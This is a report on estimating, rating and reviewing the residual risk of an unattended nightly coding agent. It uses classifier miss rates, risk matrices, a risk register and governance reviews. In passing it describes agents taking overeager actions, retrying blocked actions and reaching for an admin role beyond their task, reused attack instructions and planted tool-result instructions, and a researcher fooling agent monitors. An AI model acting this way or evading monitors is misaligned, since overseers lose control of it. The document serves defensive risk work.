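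Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic says these attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. Repeating them more often would not show how well attacks optimised against the current models would work.

The rule also shows how little the company can learn from a few months without a harmful event. If the nightly agent completes 2,500 runs in three months without one, the upper limit is 3/2,500 per run, or 12 events a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.34 events a year, the company would need almost nine years without an event, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

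A count of zero also depends on how well people looked for harmful events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the study covered and for how long. If the company would notice only half of the agent's harmful events, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

The upper limit is a pessimistic figure, so it should not go into the formula as if it were the most likely value. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events, or about 0.06% for 720 trials and 0.6% for 72. They also warn that pessimism compounds when people combine several upper limits. If three limits each have an independent 5% chance of being too low, the chance that all three are too low is one in 8,000. *The Role of Informative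 Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) similarly argues that such caution can backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The company should therefore put its best estimates into the formula and use the rule of three to check whether its tests support them.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for harms that nobody has thought of. The company could add an allowance for them, but it could not use test results to decide how large the allowance should be.

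The formula also assumes that each dangerous attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who finds one instruction that works will use it again. If all ten attempts in a year came from such an attacker, the classifier would miss every one. The company would then expect two harmful events instead of 0.34, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. Past data are a poor guide here because, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out, harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make old estimates wrong.

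An agent can also retry a blocked action without any attacker involved. After a block, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way, and the agent usually does. If it made three dangerous attempts in one run, each with an independent 17% chance of passing the classifier, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The company ends a run after three blocks in a row, which keeps this chance from growing further.

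Very large losses are another difficulty, because a short record will probably not include one. Suppose that 99% of harmful events cost $10,000 and 1% cost $10 million. The average cost is about $110,000. A company that had recorded 20 events would have an 82% chance of having seen no large loss, in which case it would estimate the average at $10,000.

Slow detection makes the severity range wrong in a similar way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reduces a loss by the share that the organisation can recover, which is the chance of detecting the event in time multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage once detected. For a potential loss of $1 million, with an 80% chance of timely detection and a 90% chance of repair, the recoverable share is 72% and the expected loss is $280,000. If the chance of timely detection is only 20%, the expected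 loss rises to $820,000. The paper warns that these inputs are linked, because a capable attacker will suppress the logs and race to finish before anyone can repair the damage. Detection is then least likely when the potential loss is greatest, so using an average detection rate understates the expected loss from the worst events.

### Can anyone put a bound on unobserved risk?

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose to deal with some of these omissions while the agent is running. Under their rule, an agent may take an action x only if:

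S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

S(x) is the agent's observed capacity to act correctly, estimated mainly from how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. B(x) is an estimated upper bound on the risk that is not visible from the action alone, and ε is a safety margin. The bound is based on three measurements: how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, whether the system treats groups of people differently, and whether a series of harmless-looking actions adds up to something harmful.

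In one example, an agent tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for approval by a second person. No single transfer breaks a rule. After four transfers, the drift measurement is at only about 2% of its alarm level. The system blocks the fifth because a separate rule detects repeated transfers just below the approval threshold.

The example supports monitoring sequences of actions, but it also shows the bound's weakness. The system caught the fraud because somebody had already written a rule for this pattern. A new kind of fraud that left the agent's usual mix of actions unchanged would not raise B(x), and the agent would go ahead.

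B(x) therefore estimates risks that leave some trace in the agent's history, and there is no good reason to believe that it is an upper bound on the rest. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge much of this. They call the rule a design principle, not a theorem, and describe the claim that three measurements are enough as a conjecture. They have not tested the system's detection rate, and they say that guarantees against an attacker who understands the system remain an open problem.

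The part of the system that adjusts the drift alarm loses two points for a false alarm and only one for a missed problem. This encourages it to raise fewer alarms, which also works against the aim of overestimating risk when in doubt.

The proposal is still useful as an alarm. The nightly agent's company could measure how often the agent normally uses each command and stop a run that looks very different. But the company should not treat a low B(x) as a reason to subtract anything from its residual risk.

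### False precision

A common objection is that these numbers are falsely precise. The company guessed two of its four inputs and borrowed a third from another company's test, yet the result, 29%, looks like a measurement. A manager might think a project with a 29% risk is safer than one with a 35% risk, although the difference means nothing.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates a residual risk score for AI agents. It multiplies a threat's frequency, how easily it can reach and exploit the system, its severity and how much it spreads, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. For a simulated warehouse robot, effectiveness is 1.527 and the residual risk score is 2,563,283. Karim and colleagues say the scores are only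 for comparison and should not be read as losses, but a seven-digit score is easy to misread as one.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, so the objection is right on that point. A range also shows which input the company most needs to investigate. The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The input with the widest range, measured as the ratio of its highest to its lowest value, therefore has the most influence. Each row of the table below changes one input and keeps the others at their original values.

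| Input | Illustrative range | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 10,000, known from the schedule | 0.34 |
| Chance of a dangerous attempt per run | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.034 to 3.4 |
| Share the classifier misses | 9% to 30% | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| Share of those that isolation does not stop | 10% to 50% | 0.17 to 0.85 |

Most published research has studied the classifier's miss rate, but the chance of a dangerous attempt matters much more here. The company can learn about that chance from its own logs. With ten attempts a year and a miss rate of 17%, the classifier should block about eight of them. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it could also block about 200 of 50,000 harmless actions, so an engineer would have to review roughly four blocked actions a week to find the dangerous ones. If the engineer found 25 dangerous actions in a year instead of eight,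 the company could divide 25 by the block rate of 0.83 to estimate 30 attempts, and would then expect about one harmful event a year instead of one every three years.

This method is much better than guessing, but several blocks may come from one agent that keeps retrying, and a type of action that the classifier always misses will never appear among the blocks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and decides what is acceptable, from evaluation, which tests how often failures occur. It argues that without evaluation, risk remains "largely declarative and symbolic". The formula for the nightly agent starts out that way and becomes less so as each input is measured.

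The ends of a range can be guesses too. With all three uncertain inputs at their lowest values, the result is 0.009 events a year, and with all three at their highest, it is 15. The company can't decide whether to run the agent from a range that wide, although all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. It should round its results to one significant figure and mark each input in the risk register as measured, borrowed or guessed. If a decision depends on a guess, the company can measure that input before letting the agent run unattended, or add a hard limit so that the guess matters less.

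## Setting the rating and deciding whether to accept it

To decide whether to run an agent estimated to cause 0.34 harmful events a year, the organisation needs a scale that converts estimates into ratings such as low, medium or high, and a risk limit that it set beforehand. Someone then has to accept or refuse the risk on the organisation's behalf.

### What each rating means

People understand words like "high" and "often" differently, so each level needs numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from a car safety standard. One level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. The standard doesn't say where the first level ends, so engineers could assign a situation that arises six times a year to either level.

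The invented company uses loss bands similar to GovTech Singapore's and adds yearly frequencies, which GovTech's scales lack. All its figures in this section are illustrative.

| Loss from one event | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | Up to once a year | Up to 10 times a year | More often |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | Up to once in 10 years | Up to once a year | More often |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Up to once in 100 years | Up to once in 10 years | More often |
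| $1 million to $10 million | Up to once in 1,000 years | Up to once in 100 years | More often |

Each time the loss rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls to a tenth. At the top of every band, a low risk therefore costs an average of at most $10,000 a year, and a high risk costs more than $100,000. If a harm could cause losses of different sizes, the company rates each size separately and uses the highest rating.

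The 0.34 events a year are overeager actions that affect systems outside the agent's machine. The company assumes that nine in ten of them would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and one in ten would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. That makes about 0.31 smaller events and 0.034 larger ones a year. Both frequencies are medium, so the harm is medium.

The bottom row is the hardest to satisfy because nobody can run an agent long enough to show that a harm happens less than once in 1,000 years. In practice, the company can rate such a harm low only if a hard limit prevents it and the company can test that limit directly.

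### Tolerance, tested controls and confidence

The company set its risk tolerance before its engineers built the agent. It will not run an unattended agent that carries any high risk, and it will accept a medium risk only with the chief operating officer's approval. The total expected loss from the agent's harms must also stay below $100,000 a year, because several medium risks together can cost more than a single high one.

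The company gives credit for an installed control only after somebody has tested it. Khoo and colleagues sort the controls in their framework into those that every team must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and those they recommend for high-risk systems. They acknowledge that a team can adopt every control and still have a serious risk. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and two capabilities may be dangerous only in combination.

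This rule raises the nightly agent's rating from medium to high. The estimate of 0.34 events a year was based on the assumption that isolation would stop 80% of the dangerous actions that got past the classifier, but nobody had checked this. Without credit for isolation, the estimate is 1.7 events a year. The company therefore collects 50 dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed and tries them against the isolated machine, with harmless stand-ins for the real systems. Isolation stops 40 of them, or 80%, which supports the original assumption and brings the rating back to medium.

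Similarly, monitoring should lower the rating only to the extent that people prevent harm after receiving an alert. OpenAI's staff received an alert about its agents two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the run continue. Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, because it gives a much lower score to a fault that is easier to detect, even though the hazard has not changed.

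The company records its best estimate as the rating and notes in a separate column of the register how far the rating could move. With the pessimistic miss rates considered earlier, the estimate rises from 0.34 to 1.5 events a year, and the rating rises from medium to high. If the company simply recorded the harm as high to allow for this, readers couldn't tell a well-measured high risk from a poorly measured medium one. The first needs stronger controls, while the second may only need better measurement. If a pessimistic but plausible estimate would make the rating high, the chief operating officer can accept the risk for no more than three months and has to say what the company will measure in that time.

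### How a grid can rank risks wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that these grids can rate the smaller of two risks higher, and that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He argued that if the severe harms are rare and the frequent ones mild, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

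Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the simple grid that Cox used to show this. It has two levels of severity and two of frequency. A risk is high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose that the line between low and high is $500,000 for severity and 0.5 events a year for frequency, and that the harms become rarer as they become more severe:

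events a year = 0.75 − loss in millions of dollars

| Harm | Loss from one event | Events a year | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | $65,000 |
| B | $375,000 (low) | 0.375 (low) | Low | $141,000 |
| C | $650,000 (high) | 0.10 (low) | Medium | $65,000 |

A manager who followed the grid would deal with A and C first, although B has a larger expected loss than the two combined. The grid misranks other harms on the line in the same way. Expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability, which on this line is 0.75 minus the loss in millions of dollars. Expected loss is greatest in the middle of the range, at a loss of $375,000, and falls to $125,000 at losses of $250,000 and $500,000, where the rating changes. Every risk rated low on the line therefore has a larger expected loss than every risk rated medium.

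Krisper repeats another of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the standard, the first would arguably be rated medium and the second high. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. An agent's small mistakes can add up in the same way. If the nightly agent broke the company's tests 200 times a year at $500 each, it would cost the company $100,000 without causing a memorable incident.

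Severe harms are normally rarer than mild ones, because organisations have usually worked hardest to prevent the worst events. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested Cox's criticism on real data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the infections in the right order. Its main fault was that the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Some medium risks turned out smaller than a low one only when the researchers added four artificial cases, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

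The test confirms that the error can happen but suggests that it may be less common than Cox's example implies. The test was small, and because none of the real infections rated above medium, it could not show whether the matrix separates medium risks from high ones. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

Organisations still use matrices because they are quick, need little data and give people from different departments something to discuss. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. Krisper would replace matrices altogether with ranges, probability distributions and simulations. Those methods avoid Cox's problem and preserve the uncertainty, but they cannot include a harm that nobody has thought of, as Krisper acknowledges.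 They also depend on the same guesses as a matrix.

The invented company uses ratings but keeps the numbers behind them. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a similar approach to drinking water safety in Alberta, Canada, where the product of frequency and consequence determines a risk's place in the matrix. They think this probably avoids rankings that are worse than random. Some errors remain at the edges of the bands. In the company's table, a loss of $11,000 every five years is medium, while a loss of $9,000 every year is low, although the second costs four times as much. For losses above $10,000, the error is at most a factor of about ten, because each of those bands spans a factor of ten. It can be larger in the lowest band, where a $100 loss twice a year counts as medium although it costs only $200 a year. When the company has to choose which of two risks to reduce first, it compares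 their expected losses rather than their ratings.

### When the rating exceeds tolerance

The risk from the nightly agent's overeager actions is medium and could plausibly be high. The company can narrow the agent's permissions, require approval for some actions, run the agent less often, transfer part of the loss, or reject this use of the agent.

Narrowing permissions is usually the best place to start. The company finds that eight of the ten actions that isolation failed to stop used the agent's right to change the shared version of the code directly. The agent doesn't need this right, since engineers read its proposals before adding them. The company removes the right and repeats the test with 50 new actions, and two get through. The estimate falls from 0.34 events a year to about 0.07, which rates as low. Even if the true miss rates are near the top of their 95% intervals, about 30%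 for the classifier and 14% for isolation, the estimate is 0.4 and the rating is medium.

By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD lets an agent built into another company's software act only within that supplier's system. IMDA explains that the supplier will have tested its agent there, but may not have tested it acting across several companies' systems.

Approval works best when the organisation can separate a few dangerous actions from the rest. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to read a private banking client's financial documents and draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth. People check the draft at critical points, and the agents make no decision about the client. The nightly agent could likewise prepare a major library upgrade and leave it for an engineer to approve.

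Reducing the number of runs is simple but often inefficient. Halving the nightly agent's original schedule would have lowered the rate from 0.34 events a year to 0.17, which is still a medium risk, and the company would have lost half the work. Dropping only the most dangerous runs, such as those on libraries that handle passwords, would be better.

Insurance or a contract can transfer part of the loss, but neither makes a harmful event less likely. If an attacker copies customers' data, a payment to the company does not make the data private again. The company therefore rates the harm without counting insurance and records any cover separately. IMDA advises organisations to specify in their supplier contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider whether the use is within their risk tolerance if the contract leaves gaps.

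If the company refuses the use, it can sometimes still automate the task. IMDA notes that fixed procedures suit some tasks better than agents do. An ordinary script could install minor library updates every night, run the tests and leave any failures to the engineers. The company would lose the agent's repairs, but it would also avoid the risk of improvised ones.

### Rules at Dayos and MSD

Dayos decides in advance which of these choices applies to each type of IT request, using its scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

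| Tier | Share of IT requests | Severity and reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low, fully reversible | Act without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate, partly reversible | Diagnose the problem, then act if an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | High, hard to reverse | Nothing |

Dayos treats the third tier as provisional. It will consider limited automation for some of these requests once it has validated better safeguards, such as real-time detection of unusual behaviour, in real environments.

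The classification still depends on judgement. Tier 1 includes requests for access, which Dayos considers fully reversible, while changes to permissions are in Tier 3. An engineer can withdraw access in seconds, but cannot undo what somebody read or copied in the meantime. An organisation that adopts this method should therefore ask whether it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. Dayos reports that replacing its ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but does not report how often the agent made a mistake. The case therefore shows that the tiers are practical, but not how safe they are.

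MSD sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, which data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. MSD doesn't consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It is building a system that enforces its policies while agents run, and will allow the higher levels of autonomy only once that system is in place.

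MSD's levels determine how much scrutiny an agent gets, not whether its remaining risk is acceptable. An agent at a high level could still have a low residual risk if its controls work well. The levels are most useful to an organisation with hundreds of agents, which cannot examine them all equally closely. Dayos's tiers are more useful for setting the limits of a single agent. A company could use both. The nightly agent would probably get a thorough review under MSD's system because it runs commands unattended.

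### Who may accept the risk

The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to stop the agent and be accountable for any loss if the harm occurs. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what an organisation may use agents for and how it manages the risk, while product teams build, test and monitor the agents. The security team sets minimum safeguards and looks for weaknesses. Leaders who are too far from the work to judge a particular agent can delegate the decision, but they should set a limit on the risk each person may accept.

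The agent's builders know best how it works, so they should supply much of the evidence. They should not make the decision alone, because they also want to see the agent in use, and a small change in a guess can change the rating. If the nightly agent's builders had assumed one dangerous attempt in 10,000 runs instead of one in 1,000, the original estimate would have been 0.034 events a year and the rating would have been low. Krisper notes that in car safety, lowering a borderline rating from the strictest class to the next can halve the development effort. Even an honest person who has to do that work will find the arguments for the lower class more persuasive.

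The accounting firm PwC separates these roles for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports in its Singapore office. The owner of the use remains accountable for it and confirms that it serves a legitimate need. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The AI Factory, another group, builds and maintains the application. Subject specialists approve each text before anyone relies on it.

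IMDA describes an arrangement at PwC in which the risk team only supports and advises. That may be enough if every draft the agent produces goes to a specialist, but if an agent acts overnight with nobody watching, the independent reviewer should also be able to block approval until the evidence is adequate.

In the fictional company, the head of engineering owns the risk but also manages the team that built the agent. The head of security therefore checks the evidence and can send it back. After that check, the head of engineering can accept low risks, and the chief operating officer decides on medium ones. A very small company may not have these roles, but it can still ask someone who did not build the agent to question the guesses.

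### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for recruitment and credit decisions, to have a risk management system. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

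The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk both be "judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit and does not specify who makes the judgement. But before accepting the remaining risk, a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider who could easily remove a dangerous permission would therefore find it hard to justify keeping it.

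Article 9 also requires regular, systematic review throughout the system's life but doesn't set an interval. Providers must test the system before they market it or put it into service, using measures and probability thresholds they defined beforehand. This is close to setting a risk tolerance in advance, although the thresholds apply to the tests and not directly to the remaining risk.

The nightly agent is probably not a high-risk system, because updating software libraries is not one of the listed uses. But if the company sold recruitment software in the EU, Article 9 could apply to that product. The company would then have to consider how the agent's changes affect the product's risks.

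Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomous operation as a defence against liability, according to a legal article on Mondaq. A company therefore cannot escape a claim over harm its agent caused by arguing that it had no control over the agent's decision. Giving the agent more freedom does not shift responsibility away from the company. A person who sues still has to prove the rest of the case, and the law does not require a rating or a register.

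### Guidance and voluntary standards

Regulatory guidance has less legal force than legislation, but supervised organisations can rarely ignore it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the sections on controls during a system's life cycle take effect a year later.

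MAS had published a draft in November 2025, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes as a set of supervisory expectations. Under the draft, institutions would have to decide which changes to a model are significant enough to require a new validation, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*. They would also need early warning triggers and the ability to switch a system off. A bank running an agent like the nightly one would therefore have good reason to record its review triggers now.

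IMDA's framework for agents is voluntary for all organisations. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they are still legally accountable for what their agents do. Following the framework may help a company show that it took care, but doesn't protect it from a claim.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. Its first version, from 2023, recommends that organisations document the negative risks that remain for users and for organisations that acquire the system. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

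ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, is more specific about approval. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept the risks that remain. The organisation must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. These requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or promise a customer that they will. They are still a good model for the nightly agent's register because they cover both approval and later review.

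### The nightly agent's register entry

To complete the entry, the company starts with the two dangerous libraries a year that it expects would cause a loss without controls. It tests the approved source with 50 known bad versions, and the source lets through five, or 10%. That would leave 0.2 events a year, a high risk. The company had given no credit for the engineers' morning review, so it tests that too. Over several weeks, it places harmless imitations of 20 bad versions, all of a kind the source had missed, among the agent's proposals. The engineers miss eight, or 40%, which reduces the estimate to 0.08 events a year and the rating to medium.

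The company relies on a hard limit to protect the customer database. The agent's credential cannot open the database, and an automatic check confirms this before each night's runs. The company assumes this protection fails 1% of the time. It has also restored a backup successfully, but does not count the backup in the rating because an attacker or a configuration error might affect both the database and its copy.

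| Harm | Before controls | Controls and evidence | After controls | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overeager action damages another system | High: 10 events a year, mostly $10,000 to $100,000 each | Classifier misses 17% (borrowed from Anthropic's test); isolation and narrower permissions miss 4% of those (measured, 2 of 50) | Low: 0.07 events a year | Low: attempts per run guessed; medium if both miss rates are near the top of their ranges |
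| A dangerous library reaches the product | High: 2 events a year, $100,000 to $1 million each | Approved source misses 10% (measured, 5 of 50); engineers miss 40% of those (measured, 8 of 20) | Medium: 0.08 events a year | Low: small tests; high if engineers miss 60% |
| An attacker steals the credential | High: 0.5 events a year, above $1 million each | Credential opens only the repository and expires each morning (measured), which limits the loss to $100,000 to $1 million; classifier misses 5.7% (borrowed, synthetic data leaks) | Medium: 0.03 events a year | Low: attack rate guessed; high if an attacker finds an instruction that reliably works |
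| The agent deletes the customer database | High: 0.05 events a year, above $1 million each | Credential cannot open the database (measured every night; 1% failure rate guessed) | Low: 0.0005 events a year | Medium: hard limit tested, but both rates guessed |

To estimate the total, the company uses a typical loss of $30,000, $300,000 or $3 million for the three upper bands. The four harms together then have an expected loss of about $40,000 a year. The rest of the entry records the decision:

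| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Nightly code maintenance, 10,000 unattended runs a year |
| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Evidence checked by | Head of security |
| Shared dependency | One supplier provides both the agent's model and the classifier |
| Tolerance | No high risks; medium risks only with the chief operating officer's approval; total expected loss below $100,000 a year |
| Decision | The chief operating officer accepts the two medium risks on 5 October 2026, for three months |
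| Conditions | By the next review, test the classifier against attacks written for this agent, repeat the engineers' test with more libraries, and count dangerous attempts in the logs |
| Next review | 5 January 2027 |
| Review triggers | A new model or classifier version; a new tool, permission or type of task; a failed database check; any harmful event; three confirmed dangerous attempts in a month |

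## What a periodic governance review examines

The company's acceptance of the nightly agent's risks expires on 5 January 2027. By then the agent will have completed about 2,500 more runs, and its model, settings or surroundings may have changed. The governance review must establish whether the rating still fits the agent that is running, and whether the company still wants to run it. The reviewers should agree beforehand which findings would make them act, because it is easy to explain away a bad result after seeing it. All figures for this agent are illustrative.

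### Agents and their owners

Reviewers start by asking which agents are running and who is responsible for each, since an agent missing from the risk register will never get a review. They should compare the register with records that nobody has to remember to update, such as issued credentials, scheduled jobs and bills from model suppliers. IMDA recommends that a central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. If reviewers find an agent without an owner, they should suspend it until somebody accepts responsibility for it.

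Many organisations would find this difficult. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% of respondents' organisations let agents use shared or generic accounts, and 31% let them act under a person's identity. In both cases, the logs may not show whether a person or an agent took an action. The survey also found that 15% of respondents were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended.

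A company can restrict the AI agents it knows about while it looks for others. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that organisations can start without a full inventory, because an agent with broad credentials and no defined role is a familiar problem.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

The reviewers next compare what the agent may do with what it has done. They need a list of its permissions exported from the systems that enforce them, because the design documents may be out of date. They also need the date the agent last used each permission. The company should remove any permission that the agent has not used since the last review. If the agent later needs one for a yearly job, an engineer can restore it for one night. Even a permission that the agent uses regularly may be broader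 than its work requires.

Permissions tend to accumulate because each new one solves an immediate problem, while removing one brings no visible benefit. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would rise by about 13 points between quarterly reviews. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a broad rule for a programming language. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of those who had written a rule had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell.

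These figures count users with at least one rule, so they do not measure how many rules each person has or how often the agent uses them. Some of the growth may also come from a change in who uses the product. Still, the share could hardly rise so quickly if people regularly deleted old rules.

A developer may write such a rule during the day to avoid repeated prompts. If a headless run in Manual mode uses the same settings at night, the rule also gives that run advance approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when somebody switches to another mode. The nightly agent's reviewers should therefore read the file even if the agent currently runs in auto mode.

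### Changes to the model, tools and suppliers

The company rated a particular combination of model, classifier, tools and settings. Reviewers check whether that combination is still running by comparing the versions recorded for the rating date with today's. Large changes should already have led to a new rating between reviews. The periodic review looks for large changes that nobody noticed and small ones that matter only together.

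Suppliers can also change how their products behave by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, but kept any default that a user or administrator had set. An organisation that had never recorded its own setting might not know which approval rule its agents were following. At PwC, the group that builds the report-drafting agent watches for model changes, so the agent's users do not have to.

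If reviewers find an unrecorded change, they should treat earlier test results as coming from a different system and repeat any test the rating depends on.

### How many run logs to read

Logs can reveal problems that caused no alert, but only if somebody reads enough of them. If a share p of all runs contain a failure, the equation behind the rule of three also gives the number of random runs, n, that a reviewer must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

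n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

At half a minute per action and five actions per run, the nightly agent's logs take 2.5 minutes per run to read.

| Share of runs with a failure | Runs to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 12 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 125 hours |

The last row applies to the company, which assumed one dangerous attempt per 1,000 runs, but the agent completes fewer runs in a quarter than that row requires a reviewer to read. The formula assumes a very large pool of runs. If exactly two of the quarter's 2,500 runs contained a dangerous attempt, a reviewer would need to read 1,941 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading 299 would give a 22% chance.

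Reviewers also have to recognise a failure when they read it. If they notice only half of the failures they read, they need to review 598 runs instead of 299 to detect a 1% failure rate.

### Choosing runs by risk

Random samples are best for estimating how often common failures occur. To find rare, serious failures, reviewers should first read the runs with warning signs. For the nightly agent, these signs include a blocked action, a connection to a new address, a run that reached its time limit, and repeated failures on the same library.

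Suppose that 125 of the 2,500 runs have a warning sign and that those runs contain 80% of the dangerous attempts. Reading all 125 takes about five hours and would reveal two attempts in an average quarter. A random sample of the same size each quarter would reveal one every two years.

Because people chose the warning signs, a new kind of failure may not have any of them. The selected runs are also unusual, so their failure rate does not apply to the rest. The company therefore adds 175 runs chosen at random from the others, for a total of 300 runs a quarter, which take about 12 hours to read.

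### What an AI reviewer adds

A language model can read every run. Suppose it flags 80% of the runs with a dangerous attempt and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In an average quarter, it would flag two real cases and 50 false ones, which an engineer could read in just over two hours. The model can also use information that the action classifier never receives. For example, if it were given the results of the tool calls, it could detect that the agent had cancelled a job belonging to somebody else.

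Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. It includes a plan to collect logs of all the company's critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

However, an AI reviewer will probably miss some of the same actions as the classifier, just as the model judges in Yang's test shared many of their misses. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of all dangerous attempts might therefore catch far fewer of those that got past the classifier, which are the most likely to have done harm. An AI reviewer that reads tool results is also exposed to any instructions planted in them, an attack that the classifier avoids.

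An agent could also try to deceive the reviewer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic and acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's agent monitors with modest effort. METR thinks this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The company that runs the nightly agent should keep the AI reviewer where the agent cannot change it, and include known bad runs among those it reviews to see whether it flags them. People should also draw their random sample from the runs the AI reviewer cleared.

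### Blocked actions, near misses and incidents

Reviewers need to see every blocked action with an engineer's verdict on whether the block was correct, every alert with its response time, and every incident, however small. The number of blocks alone can mislead. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the blocking classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but it does not report how many blocks were correct. A count of zero also needs an explanation, because someone may have switched the classifier off.

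Confirmed attempts can change a risk's rating. The company assumed that overeager agents would make ten dangerous attempts a year, of which the classifier should block about two a quarter. Suppose engineers confirm six blocked attempts in the quarter, two in each month. This is below the register's trigger of three in a month, so nobody has re-rated the risk. But if the original assumption were right, six or more would occur in only about 2% of quarters. Dividing six by the block rate of 0.83 gives about 7.2 attempts a quarter, or about 29 a year. This raises the estimate of harmful events from 0.07 to 0.2 a year, and the rating from low to medium.

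Near misses can also show that an agent has too much access. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier blocked the attempt. Even though the block worked, reviewers should ask why the agent was able to assign that role. When only a classifier has prevented severe harm, the company should add a hard limit.

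### Testing the controls and the stop mechanism

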